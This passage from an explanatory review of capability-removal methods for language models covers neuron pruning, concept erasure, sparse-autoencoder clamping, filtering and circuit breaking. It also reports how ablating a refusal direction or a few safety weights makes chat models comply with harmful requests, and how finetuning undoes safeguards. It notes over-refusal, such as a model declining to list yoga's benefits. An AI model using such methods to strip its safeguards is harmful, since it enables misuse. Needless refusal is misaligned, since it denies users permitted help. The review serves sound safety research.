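where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A neuron with an average of 0.6 on code and 0.1 on other text has a score of about 6. A neuron with averages of 2 and 1 is more active on code, but its score is only about 2, so the first would go before it.

The researchers removed 2% of a model's MLP neurons at a time, starting with the highest scores, and recalculated the scores after each step. OPT-6.7B, an older open-weight model, lost about 35% of its accuracy at predicting code by the time it had lost 5% of its accuracy on general text, and 80% by the time it had lost 20%. The method was selective, but a 20% loss of general accuracy is far more than a company would accept in a commercial model. The method worked less well when the target was Python and the retain set was code in general. That set included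 some Python, and the other languages presumably use many of the same neurons.

The effect of removing neurons also depended on the model. In OPT-1.3B, removing MLP neurons produced a gap of up to 59.6 points between the damage to code and the damage to general text, compared with 28.4 points for attention neurons. In Pythia-1.4B, the gaps for the two kinds of neuron were about equal (46.2 and 46.6 points). The researchers suspect that dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, makes neurons more specialised. OPT's developers used dropout and Pythia's did not, though the models also differ in other ways.

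The results for toxicity were better. Removing half a percent of the neurons in each kind of layer cut Llama 2 7B's share of toxic comments from 1.5% to zero, and its general knowledge score fell only from 33.6% to 33.0%. The model was not very toxic to begin with, so this was an easy test.

Pochinkov and Schoots hypothesise that their method is more likely than others to remove a behaviour rather than hide it. They did not check this with a relearning test because retraining large models costs too much. The hypothesis has modest support, because they set all of a removed neuron's incoming and outgoing weights to zero, which makes its gradients zero too, so ordinary finetuning can't bring it back. But the remaining neurons can still learn, and after an 80% drop in accuracy they still hold some of the original ability.

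### Erasing a concept with LEACE

A single direction may not capture all the information about a concept in a model's activations. *LEACE* (2023) introduced least-squares concept erasure, which removes all the information that a linear classifier could use to predict the concept. The method relies on the fact that no linear classifier can achieve a lower loss than a constant guess, for any of the usual convex loss functions, if and only if the average activation is the same for every class.

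To erase gender from descriptions of people, for example, LEACE has to move the activations so that descriptions of men and of women have the same average. Many changes would do this, and LEACE picks the smallest:

x_new = x − T⁻¹ P T (x − μ)

Here μ is the average activation over all the text. The matrix T rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, P keeps only the directions correlated with the concept, and T⁻¹ reverses the rescaling. LEACE then subtracts the result from the original activation. For a concept with two classes, LEACE removes at most one direction. In one experiment with 18 parts of speech, it removed 17 directions, whereas an older method removed 360 and still left some information behind.

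Even when the guarantee holds, a nonlinear rule or a ranking can still distinguish harmful from harmless text. For example, an activation might be a single number that is always 0 for harmless text, while for harmful text it is 1 two thirds of the time and −2 the rest of the time. Both averages are 0, so LEACE would change nothing, but checking whether the number differs from 0 would separate the two kinds of text perfectly. Ranking texts by the number would also be informative, since harmful text scores higher than harmless text two thirds of the time. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes the point about rankings in general.

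The experiments also show that a behaviour can return after perfect linear erasure. LEACE erased gender from the activations of BERT, an older language model, and a classifier used those activations to predict people's professions from short biographies. Accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%, and a measure of the gap between men and women in correct predictions fell from 0.198 to 0.084. Retraining the classifier on the erased activations raised the gap to 0.158, undoing about two thirds of the improvement.

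They then erased part-of-speech information from every layer of larger models. They had to do this one layer at a time, because each erasure changes the next layer's input. The table gives the prediction error in bits per byte of text. The last column gives the error of a program that predicts tokens using only how common each one is.

| Model | No erasure | Random directions | LEACE | Token frequencies only |
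|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 2.66 |

Removing the same number of random directions did almost no harm, so the damage came from losing information about parts of speech. After erasure, Pythia 6.9B predicted text worse than a program that ignores context. Parts of speech are an extreme case because nearly every sentence depends on them, and the researchers say experiments on much narrower concepts are still needed.

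LEACE is also a poor fit for removing dangerous knowledge because it erases information about a label. A developer could use it to stop a model's activations from showing whether a passage is about viruses, but the facts about viruses don't form a short list of classes that LEACE could equalise.

### Switching off sparse-autoencoder features

A sparse autoencoder, the tool that Rathi and Radford used to find medical tokens, offers finer control. It approximates an activation as a sum of many features, of which only a few are active at once:

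x ≈ f₁**d**₁ + f₂**d**₂ + f₃**d**₃ + …

Each feature has a fixed direction **d** and a value f for how active the feature is. A researcher can look at the texts that activate a feature, guess what it represents, and set its f to zero.

Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, tried this on WMDP's biology questions with two versions of Gemma that have about 2 billion parameters. To exclude lucky guesses, they used only questions that the model got right in all 24 orders of the answer options. For the older model, this left 172 of 1,273. (A model that always picks the longest answer would also pass this check, so it doesn't remove the flaw that O'Brien and colleagues found in WMDP.)

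One feature was active on text about natural selection and adaptation. When the researchers set it to zero, the model still answered a question about antibiotic resistance in bats correctly more than 99% of the time. They then set the feature to negative values whenever it became active, and at about −20 the model gave one particular wrong answer with a probability above 99%.

The highest natural value of this feature in their sample was 10.88, so a value of −20 pushes the activations almost twice as far in the opposite direction. This is closer to steering the model than to removing knowledge from it. The model also became confident in a wrong answer, whereas a model that lacked the knowledge should be unsure.

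Farrell and colleagues also replaced the features' directions with random ones, still applied only when the biology features were active. This worked much less well in the newer model, which indicates that the original directions mattered there. It worked just as well in the older model, so the method may simply have disrupted that model whenever those features were active.

Using 10 to 20 features, they lowered the newer model's score about as much as RMU did. The side effects on unrelated multiple-choice questions were worse than RMU's, but the loss on web text rose less. The researchers conclude that either the autoencoders or how they are used would have to change a lot. They also point out that the knowledge stays in the weights. Later work on the idea includes *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) and *Test-Time Unlearning via Sparse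 Autoencoder* (2026).

### What refusal shows about where a behaviour sits

Refusal is the clearest example of a localised behaviour. In each of 13 open-weight chat models with up to 72 billion parameters, Arditi and colleagues found a single direction whose removal largely stopped the model from refusing harmful requests, with little effect on its other abilities. Adding the direction made the models refuse even harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

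The models went on to give harmful answers, so refusal training had evidently suppressed those answers without removing the knowledge or ability needed to produce them. The effect was weaker in some models. On one set of harmful requests, the intervention succeeded 79.2% of the time with Qwen 7B but only 22.6% with Llama 2 7B when both used their default instructions, so something besides the direction also affected whether Llama 2 refused.

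*Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reached a similar conclusion by studying model weights. In Llama 2 chat models, about 3% of the weights mattered for safe answers but not for general ability. Removing these weights made the models comply with over 90% of harmful requests in a test where they had previously refused them all, and changed their general ability little.

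Knowing which weights a behaviour depends on helps more with removing the behaviour than with protecting it. Wei and Huang's team froze the 3% of weights linked to safety, but this helped only against very light finetuning. They suggest that finetuning creates new routes around the frozen weights.

Later work suggests that a single direction does not fully explain refusal. *Minionese* (2026) summarises two studies from 2025. One found families of directions that can each control refusal. The other found that recognising harm and refusing are separate, so a model's activations can still represent a request as harmful even when a jailbreak has stopped the model from refusing it.

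*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal in three chat models, including refusals of incomplete questions and of tasks that the model can't do. The directions for different kinds of refusal typically had a similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 would mean identical. Removing the safety direction almost eliminated safety refusals, but 30% to 50% of the other kinds remained. Steering was much less specific. Strengthening any of the 11 directions raised refusals of harmful and harmless requests together, and only the style of the refusals differed. The researchers explain this by a core of features that all kinds of refusal share, plus others specific to each kind.

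These results are more consistent than they seem. Refusal has several parts, but safety refusals depend on so few of them that a single ablation is often enough to remove the behavior. This also fits Jain and colleagues' finding that finetuning adds a thin "wrapper", which they could disable by deleting a few neurons.

### Does safety pretraining survive ablation?

If refusals are fragile because finetuning adds them late and in one place, refusals that a model learns throughout pretraining might be harder to remove. Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues (2025) tested this in *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* ("abliteration" is a popular name for ablating refusal). They gave 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts to six of the 1.7-billion-parameter models from Maini and colleagues' *Safety Pretraining* and to four ordinary chat models, before and after directional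 ablation, and had GPT-5 count the refusals.

The model trained with all of Maini's treatments (the safest text, rewritten text, refusals and warning tags) changed least after ablation and still refused most harmful prompts. The model trained on only the safest and rewritten text refused more harmful prompts than any other model before ablation, but lost many of those refusals afterwards. A developer who compared the two without ablation would have picked the more fragile one. Adding either refusals or tags to the rewritten text made the model more resistant to ablation.

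Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that combining treatments spreads the safety signal more widely through the model. This is plausible, but they did not measure the spread. They used the same automatic procedure on every model, and it had no effect on Qwen3, although earlier work had found a previous Qwen model highly vulnerable. The procedure may have picked an unimportant direction in Qwen3, and it could have done the same in the model that received all the treatments. An attacker who tried several directions might do better.

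The paper also says that training on refusals alone is easy to neutralise, but none of the six safety-pretraining models used refusals as its only safety measure. It reports the results only as charts without error bars, and counting refusals does not measure whether the answers were harmful. Safety pretraining probably makes refusals harder to remove with a simple ablation, but this evidence doesn't establish that they would survive a determined attempt.

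### Why ablation fails

The same part of a network often has several functions. Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026), in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, describe a feature in Llama 3.2 3B that is active on requests for conspiracy stories, such as a faked moon landing, and also on requests to write the subject line of a company email. Switching it off to reduce misinformation could make the model worse at office work. Ablating a direction can also affect other concepts. If the directions for two concepts have a cosine similarity of 0.8, ablating one leaves the other with only 60% of its length (√(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6).

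Other components can also compensate for the one removed. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) removed single attention layers while a model recalled facts, and found that another layer often made up for part of the loss. This happened even in models trained without dropout, so dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, is not the only cause. Pochinkov and Schoots recalculated their scores after every step partly for this reason.

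Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same effect when they removed single attention heads from models of several families and sizes. The repair was usually incomplete and varied widely between prompts. On some prompts, it more than made up for the removed head's contribution.

Part of it comes from the model rescaling its activations to a standard size before it produces its output. Suppose that two heads each add 2 in the direction of the right answer and the rest of the network adds 3 in a perpendicular direction. The activation is (4, 3), which has length 5, so the answer's share after rescaling to length 1 is 4/5 = 0.8. Removing one head leaves (2, 3). Dividing by the old length of 5 would give a share of 0.4, but the new length is about 3.6, so the share is about 0.55. Rescaling therefore undoes more than a third of the drop, even though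 no other component has changed what it does.

Some components normally push against the model's leading answer. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* describes a well-studied circuit that supplies the right name at the end of a sentence. When researchers remove the attention heads that supply the name, a backup head takes over and the heads that oppose it weaken. A researcher who removes one head and sees little change could therefore wrongly conclude that the head was unimportant. More dangerously, a developer could conclude that a capability is gone because it disappears on the test prompts, when a backup still produces it on others.

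Knowledge is also spread across layers. In Meng and colleagues' causal tracing of simple facts about named subjects, restoring the single most important activation recovered less than half of the lost probability of the right answer. A skill such as designing an experiment presumably draws on far more of the network, most of which the model also needs for harmless work.

### Ablating a behaviour and ablating a capability

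Ablation can change a behaviour with few side effects. A developer can stop a model from doing something in ordinary use by removing a component that the behaviour depends on, and the experiments on toxicity and refusal suggest that removing a few such components is often enough. Ablation is worth trying for an unwanted tendency in a hosted model, where users can't restore what was removed, as long as the developer tests a wide range of prompts and checks that the model still refuses what it should. Safeguards are vulnerable for the same reason, because anyone who has the weights can look for the components they depend on and remove them.

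The evidence for removing a capability is much weaker. The developer has to disable every mechanism behind it, including backups and any that a little training could rebuild. None of the experiments on toxicity, coding or biology measured how quickly finetuning restored the target, and the one on biology left the knowledge in the weights. Pochinkov and Schoots came closest to removal, but did considerable damage to the rest of the model. Someone could settle the question for small models fairly inexpensively by removing a skill this way and comparing how fast the model relearns it with how fast a model that never had the skill learns it.

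## Choosing and combining methods for hosted and open-weight models

A developer can rule out many of these methods by answering five questions:

- Is the model still to be trained? Filtering, adding text and gradient routing all need a pretraining run.
- Will anyone be able to download the weights? If so, users can leave out steering altogether, and a little finetuning can reverse most changes to a finished model.
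- Is the target knowledge or a tendency? Removing text works better on knowledge, and adding text works better on tendencies.
- Do some users legitimately need the capability? If so, the developer needs a way to give it to them alone.
- How much can a determined opponent spend? Hiding a capability may be enough against casual misuse, but not against someone who can pay for retraining.

The answers lead to very different choices for a laboratory about to pretrain an open-weight model than for a company that has only a finished one.

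### A laboratory about to pretrain an open-weight model

Suppose a laboratory plans to publish a new model's weights and doesn't want the model to help anyone make a pathogen more dangerous. The laboratory mostly needs to keep knowledge out of the model, and it still controls the training text, so it should start by filtering that text. It should set the filter to remove too much rather than too little, because it can't take the weights back once people have downloaded them.

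Some virologists may need what the filter removes. The laboratory could train add-on weights on virology text and keep them on its own servers for vetted users, or it could use GRAM to confine virology to a module and delete that module from the public copy. Add-on weights are safer if the laboratory can label virology text well, but GRAM makes more sense if many labels are missing.

AE Studio's *GRAM momentum edition*, a newsletter from the company that developed GRAM with Anthropic, promotes deleting modules before release. It repeats a claim that the removed knowledge stayed removed even when attackers tried to train it back in. But the researchers tested only a limited attacker, so the evidence doesn't fully support the claim.

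To discourage tendencies such as deceiving users, the laboratory can also add documents about well-behaved AI systems late in pretraining and then train refusals in the usual way. Both steps should help with ordinary users, but someone with the weights can train the model to behave differently.

The opponent's budget is the hardest part of this case. O'Brien's team tested their filtered models against an attack that cost roughly $50 in computing. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, assumed that an opponent might spend a seven-figure dollar sum attacking OpenAI's open-weight model. None of the filtering experiments described so far tested an attack with a budget near that size.

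### Combining filtering with circuit breaking

Someone can also get around a filter by pasting the missing text into the prompt. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet the abstracts of 1,000 hazardous biology papers and had it write multiple-choice questions about them. They wanted questions that an expert could already answer and that a non-expert would find hard without the abstract but trivial with it. They then tested their models with and without the abstracts.

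The filtered models did well when given the abstract. Adding circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's activations on hazardous text, made them much worse at using the abstract, even though it contained the answer. Another version combined circuit breaking with latent adversarial training, which finetunes a model while disturbing its activations to provoke the unwanted behaviour. Filtered models with either version of circuit breaking were also more resistant to prompts with solved examples and to attacks on their activations.

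However, no combination withstood an attacker who finetuned the model and then gave it the abstract. The finetuning presumably undid the circuit breaking, and the abstract supplied the information the filter had removed.

O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right text with a search tool could read it themselves, so the model may add little. This is fair for their test, since the questions were meant to be trivial for anyone with the abstract. It is less reassuring for harder tasks that the test did not cover, such as turning 20 technical papers into a workable plan.

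For a hosted model, the same weakness can be useful. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a provider could keep restricted papers in a database and let the model search it only when helping trusted users. The provider could then offer one filtered model to everyone and update the database without retraining. It would have to serve trusted users without circuit breaking, which would stop the model from using the papers. It would also have to watch for other users pasting in such papers, which it can do because their prompts pass through its servers.

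### Could a model work out what the developer withheld?

A more capable model that knows enough ordinary biology and reasons well might work out the dangerous part for itself, without anyone supplying the missing text. It would use the same abilities that make it useful for legitimate research, so a developer could prevent this only by making the model worse at science in general. Siddiqui and colleagues list this ability to re-derive harmful information from harmless data among the problems with filtering. A model with a web browser could also look the information up.

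Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues reply that withholding knowledge still helps. If a user fed a hosted model huge amounts of virology text so that it could derive instructions for a weapon, the developer could notice and intervene before the model answered. The model might also have to process millions of tokens that a model trained on virology would not need. But nobody can monitor an open-weight model running on someone else's computer, so only the extra computation would slow an attacker.

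Another reply to the re-derivation objection is that some facts can't be derived. A model can calculate how long a stone takes to fall, but not which of several reasonable laboratory protocols worked when someone tried them. The objection is therefore weaker when the withheld knowledge had to be discovered by experiment than when it follows from general principles.

There is little direct evidence for either side. O'Brien's 6.9-billion-parameter models had no instruction finetuning and answered single questions, so the experiments could not show what a strong reasoning model would work out over many steps. The objection gives good reason to expect filtering to become less effective as models improve, but it is a weak argument for leaving the dangerous text in, because a model trained on that text doesn't have to work the information out.

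### What developers say they do

OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, open-weight models announced in August 2025, provide some evidence from larger reasoning models. In one sentence of the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI explains that it filtered harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge, out of the pretraining data by reusing filters from GPT-4o, an earlier hosted model. Wallace and colleagues add that OpenAI cut several biology datasets roughly in half. OpenAI doesn't say how much text the filters removed.

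Wallace and colleagues compared the larger gpt-oss model with o4-mini, a hosted model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been cut in the same way. They trained both to stop refusing and found that gpt-oss did about as well on biology as its general ability would predict. They concluded that filtering "did not lead to easy wins", but the comparison mainly tests the effect of halving the biology data. A model that sees a fact 50 times instead of 100 will probably still learn it, so the result is weak evidence against removing hazardous documents altogether.

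The researchers also simulated a well-funded attacker. They rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought its refusal rate close to zero without lowering its general ability. They then trained it to answer biology questions, including WMDP's, with a web browser. The resulting model scored one point higher than o3, a hosted OpenAI model, on one of OpenAI's own biology tests and lower on the rest. It was also worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols.

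OpenAI decided to publish the gpt-oss weights partly because it had already judged o3 to be below its "High" risk threshold, and other open-weight models scored at or near gpt-oss's level on most of the biology tests. The argument is that the model adds little to what attackers can already get. This could be true even if the filter removed nothing. Developers have to make the argument again for each release, because both the model and the alternatives change.

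METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the method and made 17 recommendations. OpenAI reported adopting nine, and METR believes OpenAI at least partly addressed all six of the most urgent recommendations.

Developers are no more specific about hosted models. In the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI says it filters data to reduce personal information and uses classifiers to help keep out harmful or sensitive material, such as sexual content involving minors. This description is too vague for an outsider to judge whether the filtering removed any dangerous capability.

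In July 2026, after reports that US officials were considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models, Anthropic published a statement of its position by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. He opposes such bans and describes open-weight models without dangerous capabilities as a public good. He calls for mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, before release. Amodei argues that open-weight models may be riskier because developers can't easily monitor or withdraw them. He also doubts that wide access always favours defenders, since a capable model might help someone weaponise a virus quickly while a defence could take years.

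The statement names modular training, the approach behind GRAM, as a promising way to make open-weight models safer. Anthropic helped develop GRAM and competes with companies that publish their weights, so it has an interest in this debate. Its proposal to test models before release would be useful even if GRAM doesn't work, because testing could show which methods actually remove a capability.

### A company that has only a finished model

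Suppose a company runs a customer-service chatbot on a downloaded open-weight model. It can't change the pretraining data or stop others from downloading the original. It can only control its own service, so suppressing unwanted behaviour is a reasonable goal. It might begin with a system prompt, then try steering, ablation or a short round of safety finetuning if the prompt isn't enough. It could use model editing for a few exact facts, such as a home address. If it also quantises the model to save money, it should repeat its safety tests on the quantised version.

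A company that can use a model only through someone else's service can change the prompt, but it can't edit or ablate the model because it can't access the weights or activations.

The choice is harder if the company already has a finished model and wants to publish its weights. Safety finetuning would leave dangerous knowledge easy to recover. The best-supported way to remove that knowledge is to unlearn the subject and then distil the result into a randomly initialized model, which could cost almost as much as pretraining. If the company can't afford that, keeping the model hosted is safer.

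*A Systematic Study of Training-Free Methods for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Si, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared several of the quicker options on four open-weight chat models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. It covered prompts, steering and changes to how a model chooses its next token, but not methods that edit the weights. The table shows some of its results for Mistral 7B. Goal prioritisation is a prompt that tells the model to put safety first and includes two worked examples. DoLa compares the predictions of later and earlier layers. ROSE penalises tokens that the model gives high probability when a prompt invites bad behaviour.

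| Method | Refuses harmful requests | Refuses harmless requests | Automated attack (GCG) succeeds | General knowledge | Writing score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.5% | 9% | 78% | 55.6% | 8.2 |
| Llama 2's system prompt | 90% | 23% | 10% | 52.1% | 7.8 |
| Goal prioritisation | 99% | 38% | 1% | 32.8% | 8.9 |
| Steering towards refusal | 75% | 19% | 39% | 55.6% | 5.6 |
| DoLa | 70% | 5% | 77% | 55.6% | 8.2 |
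| ROSE | 82.5% | 12% | 18% | 52.4% | 7.2 |

The plain system prompt looks like a good first choice. Goal prioritisation stopped more attacks, but with it the model refused over a third of the harmless requests and did much worse on general knowledge questions. Si and colleagues suspect that the longer prompt interfered with the model's understanding of the questions.

Settings did not transfer reliably between models. The same kind of steering towards refusal lowered Llama 3 8B's refusal rate on harmful requests from 90.5% to 85.5%. ROSE more than doubled the time Llama 2 7B took to answer, from 8.6 to 19.3 seconds.

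The researchers counted refusals by searching for stock phrases, so nonsense counted as compliance. One steering method meant to reduce bias cut Llama 3 8B's refusals to 7%, but the model's writing score also fell from 7.5 to 1.0. The model was probably producing gibberish rather than harmful advice.

Si and colleagues tested eight combinations of methods on Llama 2 7B, and none improved safety, truthfulness and bias together without side effects. They rated the combination of a system prompt, steering towards truthfulness and DoLa best overall. But it raised refusals of harmless requests from 40% to 83%, which would make it a bad choice for a customer-service chatbot.

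### Comparing the methods

In this table, durability means how well a method holds up against someone who has the weights and can finetune them.

| Method | Cost | Access needed | Main side effects | Durability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering text | Low for the filter, high if pretraining has to be repeated | Corpus and pretraining run | Loss of harmless text on related subjects | Weak to fairly strong for knowledge in language models; poor in protein models |
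| Adding or rewriting text | Moderate; a short final stage can be enough | Corpus and pretraining run | Some loss of general ability | Partly survives ordinary finetuning; little tested against determined attackers |
| Gradient routing | One slightly less efficient pretraining run | Pretraining run and some labels | Some damage to related subjects | Close to filtering in small models |
| Unlearning, then distillation | Up to about the cost of pretraining | Original model and training text | Gaps left by unlearning; possible transfer of the teacher's traits | Strong in small models after a full reset; weaker for hazardous knowledge after a partial one |
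| Pruning, quantisation or low-rank approximation | Low | Weights | May weaken refusals or restore unlearned knowledge | Little evidence of removal |
| Model editing | Low for a few facts | Weights and a named subject | Damage that grows with the number of edits | Low |
| Permanent ablation | Low | Weights and activations | Damage to other functions of the same components | Largely untested; probably low for capabilities |
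| Steering | Slightly slower answers | Control of the running model | Worse writing when strong | None, because users can leave it out |
| *Comparison:* system prompt | A few extra tokens | Any access that allows one | Refusal of harmless requests | None, because users can leave it out |
| *Comparison:* refusal finetuning | Low | Weights and example answers or preferences | Refusal of harmless requests | Low |
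| *Comparison:* circuit breaking | Low | Weights, a forget set and a retain set | Small on most tests; blocks use of supplied text | Low, even against harmless finetuning |
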